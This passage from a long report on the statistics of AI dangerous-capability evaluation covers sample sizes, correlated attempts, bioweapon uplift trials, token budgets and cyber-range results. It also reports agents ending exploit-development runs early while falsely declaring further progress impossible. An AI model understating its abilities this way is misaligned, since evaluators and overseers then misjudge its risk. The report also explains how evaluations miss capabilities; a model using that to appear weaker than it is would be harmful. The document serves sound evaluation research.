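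Testing more capabilities raises the chance of error. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold rate, ten independent tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly clear at least one about 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which raises the number of attempts needed per capability from 299 to 528. The Simes correction ranks the results by strength and applies a less strict standard to the weaker ones, but by itself it supports only the conclusion that at least one capability is below its threshold.

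A developer needs such a correction when a report clears capabilities one by one and any single mistake would matter. The claim that the model lacks all ten capabilities doesn't need one, because that claim is wrong only if at least one capability is present, and the test for that capability already has at most a 5% chance of clearing it. In studies that look for evidence of harm, a strict correction can also work against safety by making harm harder to report. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks in such studies.

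### How large public test suites are

Kaur applied the same arithmetic to eight public suites of safety tests. Kaur calls the main danger false certification, which happens when a model that sometimes produces harmful output produces none during the test. The table gives the probability of this for several rates of harmful output and numbers of prompts, along with the number of prompts needed to bring it below 5%.

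| True rate of harmful output | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

XSTest has 250 prompts, AdvBench has 520, and the largest of the eight suites, a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100. Seven of the eight are big enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, but none is big enough to rule out 1 in 1,000. A clean result on AdvBench puts the rate below about 1 in 174.

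These suites illustrate the arithmetic but do not measure dangerous capabilities. AdvBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that refuses every request about pathogens may still contain a great deal of information about making them, and one that always complies may give useless instructions. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to detect models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur also assumed the rates of harmful output, so the audit compares the suites' sizes and not their quality.

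The 5% standard is a convention, and Kaur shows how a regulator could replace it with one based on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The test result must then move the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harmful output rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate takes 915 prompts, none of which produces harmful output. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 it takes 9,204, and for 1 in 10,000 it takes 92,097. The last figure might be practical for single questions, but would be far less so for attempts at breaking into a network, each of which may use millions of tokens.

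### When attempts are not independent

All these numbers depend on the attempts being independent. That is often a reasonable assumption when testers repeat one task from a fresh start, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. If the testers turn that randomness off, ten attempts may be nearly identical. The assumption also fails when each attempt builds on the last. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each adapted to the previous answer, has run only one trial.

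Within a suite, the usual problem is that testers write many prompts from a few templates. A model that fails on one version of a task will probably fail on the other versions too, so each extra version adds less information than a new task would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts in each group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

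Suppose a campaign has 300 failed attempts, covering ten versions of each of 30 tasks, and the correlation between attempts at the same task, ρ, is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound on the average success rate rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the formula for zero successes gives only a rough approximation. The better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary around an average from one group of attempts to another. For this campaign it gives an upper bound of 1.4%, so the correlation weakens the result by less than the approximation suggests.

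It can be hard even to tell what a published count refers to. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that on four of 328 prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The count can be used to estimate the share of prompts that can draw a harmful response, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users. Attempts are dependent in a more serious way when a whole campaign shares a flaw, and this can't be detected by counting attempts within that campaign.

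### What an average over tasks hides

Tasks in a suite also differ in difficulty, so an agent's success rate often varies widely between them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats each task as having its own success rate for a given agent, and notes that the average hides this variation. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the agent based on a model labelled Sol completed eight tasks on every attempt, twelve on only some attempts and five on none. The agent might still be able to complete those five, since eight failed attempts at a task leave a success rate of up to 31% plausible.

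For a dangerous capability, the average success rate across tasks may be the wrong quantity to bound. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks. Pooling the 400 attempts puts its average success rate below 0.75%. But the model might succeed on a fifth of its attempts at one task and never on the others. Its average would then be only 0.5%, and it would still fail all 400 attempts 11% of the time. A criminal whose target resembled that one task would need only a few attempts. Evaluators can avoid implying that the 400 attempts ruled this out by reporting the upper bound for each task, which is 26% here.

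Research on repeated sampling shows that a few attempts can miss much of what a model can do. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. An even smaller model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. These models are now very old, but for any model, a small chance of success on each attempt adds up over many attempts.

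The same study contains a much stronger negative result. All eight Pythia models scored zero on the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. That puts the success rate on any one problem below about 0.03%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the Pythia models had seen less code in training than the others. That possible explanation, together with so many failures, is a good reason to believe that the models could not solve these problems under the conditions tested.

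Brown and colleagues also note that a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. A claim that a capability is absent therefore needs a realistic limit on attempts. The risk also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer to 82.9% of problems within 100 attempts and to 98.44% within 10,000. But when automatic methods such as majority voting picked the answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. While a thief knows at once when a break-in has worked, someone with 10,000 laboratory protocols, of which one is correct, may have no practical way to find it.

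*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why the average success rate across problems rises so slowly with more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so its chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed this for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. The average improves much more slowly because a few problems with tiny success rates remain unsolved long after the rest.

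In a hypothetical suite, half the tasks have a success rate of 10% per attempt and the other half 0.1%, for an average of about 5%. Fifty attempts at each task would solve about 52% of them, nearly all from the easier half. If every task had the average rate, the same number of attempts would solve about 93%. The average rate thus overstates how many tasks extra attempts will solve, and it is a poor guide to the hard tasks, which may be the dangerous ones.

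### Forecasting successes that testers have not seen

Since large numbers of attempts take a lot of computing, researchers have tried to predict their results from smaller samples. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the main obstacle is that with n attempts at a task, testers cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from any rate well below 1/n. They therefore fit a curve to the spread of success rates across all the tasks, chosen so that the share of rates below 1/n matches the share of tasks the model never solved. The method thus assumes that every unsolved task has a small success rate above zero. On artificial data, it needed between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computing that the standard method did.

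Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, improve on this by fitting a beta-binomial model directly to the counts of successes and failures, and by devoting more of the attempts to the hardest tasks. They checked their forecasts against 10,000 real attempts at each problem, and the forecasts were much closer to the true results than those of earlier methods. But this method also assumes that every task has a success rate above zero, so it cannot show that a task is impossible. It also needs some successes to work from, because if every attempt at every task fails, the best-fitting success rate is zero, and so is the forecast for a million attempts.

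Testers can also get more information from each failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. They calculated the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, such as a sentence on how to make chlorine gas, rather than waiting for one to appear. They then used the ten most dangerous queries in a small sample to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger sample would be. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their main method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The method suits short answers that testers can write down in advance. Testers couldn't calculate such a probability for a break-in that takes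 thousands of commands, because there is no single correct text.

### Testing a long task in stages

For long tasks, evaluators can divide the work into milestones and start the model from a prepared state at each one, as Phuong and colleagues did in 2024. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what failure on every attempt at every milestone implies about an attacker who keeps trying. The answer depends heavily on how much progress the attacker loses after each failure.

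Suppose an attacker has 100 tries in total to pass four milestones, and each try at a milestone succeeds 1% of the time. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, for example because the defenders reset the network, finishing takes four successes in a row, and the chance is about one in a million. If the attacker keeps every milestone already passed, for example because stolen passwords still work, any four successes are enough, and the chance is almost 2%.

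Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They ask how many tries an attacker could have with the evaluators still 97.5% confident that the chance of finishing is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the attacker keeps all progress.

The figure of 169 is impressive for so few tests. In the worst case still plausible after the forty failures, each milestone has a success rate of about 9%, so the chance of passing all four in a row is only about 0.006%. Evaluators who tested only the whole task would need about 367 failures for every attempt the attacker could make. But the calculation holds only if the attacker has to pass every milestone in order and has no other route. The success rates in the prepared states must also be at least as high as the attacker's would be, whatever the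 attacker has learned along the way. The forty failures do not test any of these assumptions.

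## Negative results in trials with human participants

Many of the threats that worry evaluators involve a person getting help from a model, rather than a model acting alone. Researchers study these threats with uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with AI help and others with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Uplift is the increase in success that the AI help provides. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* expresses it as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, so 1 means no uplift. The best-known trials concern biology, but Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) apply the method to hacking in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

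A single success proves much less in an uplift trial than in a test of a model alone, because some people succeed without AI. Researchers have to compare two uncertain success rates, and a negative result means they did not detect a difference.

Two early trials, both published in 2024, found no statistically significant benefit from access to a language model. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, note that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64) and that the models dated from summer 2023. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88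 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI help has no effect. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 5%. A high p-value can mean that the help has no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one.

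In a 1995 note titled "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned doctors against treating a trial that fails to find an effect as if it had shown there was none. The title has faults as a general rule, but it is a fair warning about small trials, which often have little power, or chance of detecting an effect, even when the effect is large. Power corresponds to the detection probability q in a test of a model alone, except that power depends on the size of the effect. RAND's trial had only 15 teams, so it could have revealed an enormous benefit from AI but not a moderate one.

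### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no protocols or lessons on the equipment, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

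The five tasks together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was success at the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling two pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

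The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The gaps were similar, at 14 percentage points in the full group and 17 among regular attenders, but anyone who looked only at significance would conclude that AI had no effect in the full group and helped the regular attenders. The comparison among regular attenders is weaker in one respect, because people who drop out may differ between groups.

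Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They added this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

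Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The AI group led at every step except the last step of DNA assembly. The steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few people who start quickly can put their group ahead throughout a task. The chance of a lead at 21 or more steps if AI made no difference is therefore higher than the roughly five in a million it would be if the steps were independent. Hong and colleagues also treated each person's furthest step as one observation, and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is moderate evidence of a benefit that the main outcome did not detect.

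### What the trial could have detected

From pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to succeed at the workflow without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. In a companion forecasting study, subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were about 6%, which left the trial "underpowered", in the paper's word.

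A low base rate matters because the same ratio then corresponds to a smaller difference. The planned effect was slightly more than a doubling, from a base of 18.8%. To have even an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, with a one-sided 5% test, a trial would need about 250 people in each group:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 250

The first bracket combines the 5% error rate with the 80% power, the second measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. Reaching the 90% power in the original plan would take about 350 people per group.

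Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the groups it had, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A non-significant result therefore had about a 64% chance of occurring if AI doubles the odds, and at least a 95% chance if AI has no effect. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, for doubled odds against no effect. For a reader who thought the two equally likely, a non-significant result lowers the probability of doubled odds from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for tripled odds against no effect lowers the probability of tripled odds from 50% to about 22%.

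The counts are more informative than "not significant" because the AI group did slightly worse, with 4 successes in 77 compared with 5 in 76 for the other group. If we use the base rate that best fits the data under each hypothesis, these results are about 2.6 times as probable if AI has no effect as they are if AI doubles the success rate, and almost 40 times as probable as they are if AI multiplies the rate by five.

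### A larger gain on computer-based tasks

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their 57 novices answered biology questions and solved programming problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were "4.16 × more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, so much of the evidence comes from a small group.

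Both studies offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the contrast. A floor effect, in which a real benefit stays hidden because the task is so hard that hardly anyone succeeds, explains only part of it. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16 in the laboratory too, about 17 of the 77 people should have completed the workflow, but only four did. Seventeen completions would give a risk ratio of about 3.4, which is outside the trial's interval. The low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval would give a ratio of about 2.4, which is just inside the trial's interval.

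A model can supply the whole answer to a written question, but a person in a laboratory still has to keep cells alive. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Uplift also varies among computer tasks. On one of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, a long virology problem, people scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have removed the need for the help that AI provides best. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

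Participants may also have lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many people went wrong before hands-on skill could matter. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they reread the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. But many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may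 have been as high as 41%.

That figure is probably too high for the group as a whole, because people who arrived at a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, much of the failure came from bad advice on a problem that a model could in principle solve from text alone. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. This argument draws on the professional experience of SecureBio's scientists, not on a trial.

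Novices may also have used the models poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the benchmark LAB-Bench, the models scored 0.61 and novices with AI scored 0.42. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed culture is an obvious thing to ask about. People who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture, but this is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions. An uplift trial measures how well people perform with a model's help, so a negative result is weaker evidence about what the model can do than about what those people can do with it.

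### Trials with newer models

The models in both studies are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices and cope better with poorly written prompts. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift in a new laboratory trial, though they cannot show how much more.

Participants in more recent trials have written plans. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks on a dangerous planning task with AI and 37% with the internet alone. The difference was significant, but no plan was fully viable. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran one of the largest trials so far, with 527 participants and a then-unreleased Amazon model. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the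 plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

The decision rule affects how to read the negative results for the other three. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if AI raised a score by at least 10% of its range and the increase was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. These requirements guard well against false alarms, but they make real uplift easier to miss. If each of two independent comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Under such a rule, a smaller and noisier study is also more likely to find no material uplift.

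### Naming the largest acceptable uplift

Equivalence testing reverses that incentive. Before the trial, researchers set a margin, the largest uplift they would accept. Afterwards, they conclude that uplift is acceptably small only if the entire confidence interval lies below the margin. A small trial produces a wide interval, so it fails to show this. The full procedure also checks for a large effect in the other direction, but only the upper limit matters for safety. Testing a model's success rate against a threshold works the same way.

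*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends this approach in place of claims of "no significant difference", on the grounds that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It also recommends 95% power to detect the smallest uplift of concern, such as a fivefold increase. The margin should depend on how much harm an uplift of that size would cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Anyone who finds that doubling unacceptable needs a margin below fivefold.

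The margin largely determines how large the trial must be. The table gives the approximate number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of ruling out a given uplift, with a 5% error rate, when AI in fact makes no difference.

| Uplift to rule out | If 6.6% succeed without AI | If 18.8% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 70 | 20 |
| Threefold | 145 | 45 |
| Twofold | 365 | 110 |
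| 1.5-fold | 1,070 | 325 |

Active Site's groups of 76 and 77 were large enough to test for a fivefold effect, even at the low base rate, and the upper limit of 2.62 rules out an effect that large. Hong and colleagues had not named a margin in advance, which would normally leave room to choose a convenient one afterwards, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gave its fivefold example three weeks before their results appeared. With a twofold margin, the trial would not have shown that uplift was acceptably small.

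The trial is also more reassuring in absolute terms than the ratio suggests. A standard calculation puts the difference between the groups between 10 percentage points in favour of the internet and 7 points in favour of AI. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the result was very informative, partly because it surprised most of the experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. If 27% of people with AI could have completed the workflow, as the forecasters expected, the chance of four or fewer successes in a group of 77 would have been about one in a million. Righetti adds that the trial established how well novices do without AI, which would make a later finding of, say, 15 points of uplift easier to interpret.

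Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not have a very large effect on how often novices completed these tasks in eight weeks. The result is harder to apply to a real attacker. An attacker would have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, which the trial left out, but might also have more than eight weeks and better software built around the model. Righetti thinks it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI would do outside them. The trials also measure an average effect across participants, while a biological attack might need only one unusually capable person.

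## How the computing budget changes what a test finds

The people in the Active Site trial had eight weeks to finish. Evaluators who test a model acting alone also set a limit, usually on tokens, hours, money or turns (a turn is one response from the model). In the invented network test, each attempt could use at most 2.5 million tokens. If a run ends because it reached its limit, nobody knows what the model would have done next, so the failure is weaker evidence that the capability is absent than a wrong final answer would be.

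### Runs that end at a limit

Statisticians call such a run a right-censored observation. The term comes from survival analysis. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived longer than the study. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply the idea to language models. Let T be the number of tokens the model would need to finish and C the token cap. If T is no greater than C, evaluators see a finished answer and can mark it. Otherwise, they learn only that the model needed more than C tokens, not whether its answer would have been right.

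In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model tried three times to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. In one attempt, it reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic slip and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In the remaining attempt, it was testing small primes one by one and had reached 43 when it hit the cap of 4,096 tokens. It might well have reached 97 with a larger cap, but under simple scoring this attempt gets zero, the same as the wrong answer.

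For agents, the natural measure is the time to success, which *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) defines as the number of interactions an agent needs to complete a task. The paper treats the limit on interactions as a censoring time, so a run that reaches the limit without success shows only that the agent did not complete the task within that many interactions.

Suppose seven of the ten failed attempts in the network test ran out of tokens, and the model gave up in the other three. With unlimited tokens, none, some or all of those seven might have succeeded, and there is no way to tell from the log how many. The upper confidence bound of 26% calculated from the ten failures therefore applies only to the rate of success within 2.5 million tokens.

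Leaving out the unfinished runs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that of 100 runs, 10 finish correctly, 10 finish incorrectly and 80 hit the cap. The accuracy among finished runs is 50%, but the chance of success within the budget is only 10%. Jiang and colleagues also point out that which runs finish depends on the budget, so the accuracy among finished runs can't be compared across budgets.

### The curve of success against budget

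Evaluators can get more out of the same runs by recording when each success came. They can then plot a success curve:

S(t) = share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens

Evaluators can use one set of long runs to find the result for every smaller budget, by counting the successes that came before that budget would have run out. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, which is reasonable if it doesn't know the limit.

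The curve can only rise or stay level. If it is still rising at the cap, the model was still finding new solutions when the testers stopped, so the final score is a lower bound, and failure on a harder task is weak evidence that the model can't do it. If the curve is level over a wide range of budgets, there is some reason to think that more tokens, used in the same way, would add little.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) decides whether a curve has levelled off by comparing the score at the token cap with the score at half the cap. Growth of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens counts as a plateau. For a benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each, that means at most one of the 500 runs first succeeded in the second half of the token budget.

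The rule doesn't help when a model has never succeeded, which is usually the case with a negative result. Before the first success, the curve is flat at zero whether the model is close to a solution or far from one. To tell these cases apart, testers also need to plot partial progress, such as the number of steps completed.

### What larger budgets have revealed

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments by the institute and the AI security company Irregular. Each reran some of its private cyber tests with a much larger budget than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read at once, software condensed it so the run could continue.

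The models AISI tested solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, four times the cap in the invented test, would have recorded that the models couldn't solve those tasks. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. A criminal could afford the larger budget, because the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that results may differ for other kinds of task.

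To show why this matters for safety decisions, AISI describes a model that might succeed in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose a reader thinks a new model is equally likely to be like this one or to be unable to do the task at all. If ten independent attempts with 2 million tokens each all fail, the probability that the model has the capability falls from 50% to 37%. With 50 million tokens each, it falls to 3%.

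McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, extended the work beyond cybersecurity in June. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same software and the same large budgets on five benchmarks, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. They added existing data from two cyber tests, for a total of seven benchmarks and 12 models, though only two of the models were tested on all seven. The models could submit answers up to 999 times per run. The table compares the usual budget for each of the five main benchmarks with the largest budget tested. The last column divides the gain by the size of the budget increase to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

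| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
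| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its usual budget was already close to the cap. All six models were still improving when they reached the cap. All ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were also still improving at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

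AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, measures the effect using the 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation (discussed in a later section), because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

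AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most important for safety. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a cap that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's. AISI estimated that the trend in time horizons across the past year's models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

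AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap to compare models over time, though it says the cap understates what they can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, explains that without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons. With the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed it, the model solved the sixth every time too, so the cap had caused its earlier failures on that task.

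### The Last Ones

The clearest example of a budget hiding a capability is The Last Ones, a cyber range that requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a budget of 10 million, every model would have failed, and evaluators could not have told from those failures which models could finish with more.

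*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. No model completed an attack, but the best run completed 22 steps. A test that counted only completed attacks would have scored every model zero, even though the step counts gave good reason to expect a success before long.

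In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its performance was still improving at that limit.

The same model failed to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Because the model had changed, the earlier version might really have been unable to complete Cooling Tower, but within weeks that result no longer applied to the newer version.

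### Agents that stop before the limit

A large budget makes no difference if the agent doesn't use it. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two openly available models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on 41 tasks in developing attacks from known software flaws. Each task has 16 levels of progress, which software verifies. A run could last up to 2,000 turns, but the agents ended more than 90% of their runs early, for example by declaring that further progress was infeasible.

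Kang and colleagues then made the agents continue. They measured coverage, the share of the 16 levels that an agent reached in at least one of three runs, averaged over 21 tasks that a stronger model had already completed. Every condition had a limit of 2,000 turns.

| Condition | MiMo coverage | DeepSeek coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides when to stop | 32.4% | 25.3% |
| Software makes it continue | 53.3% | 49.1% |
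| Software also manages the record of earlier work | 67.0% | 51.8% |

The budget was 2,000 turns in all three conditions, but MiMo's coverage was twice as high in the last as in the first. Evaluators therefore need to report how much of the budget the agent used and what happened when it tried to stop, along with the size of the budget.

These figures compare separate runs, but Kang and colleagues also found progress within single runs. Of 116 runs in which DeepSeek stopped and had to continue, 53 then reached at least one more level.

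The agents' own judgments were unreliable too. In summaries of their work, they sometimes wrote that a level they had not yet reached was impossible for that task. DeepSeek later reached the level in the same run in 10.6% of these cases, and MiMo did in 13.7%. In comparable runs without such a judgment, DeepSeek reached the level 21.8% of the time and MiMo 28.7%. This gap exaggerates how well the judgments predict difficulty, because the comparison counted success at any point in the run. An agent's statement that something is impossible is therefore some evidence that it is hard, but only weak evidence that the agent can't do it.

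Making an agent keep working has diminishing returns. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 levels between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. It also gained about half as much on the 20 tasks that the stronger model had not completed. The study covers two models and flaws in a single piece of software, so the size of the effect may be very different for other models or software.

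### When more tokens do not help

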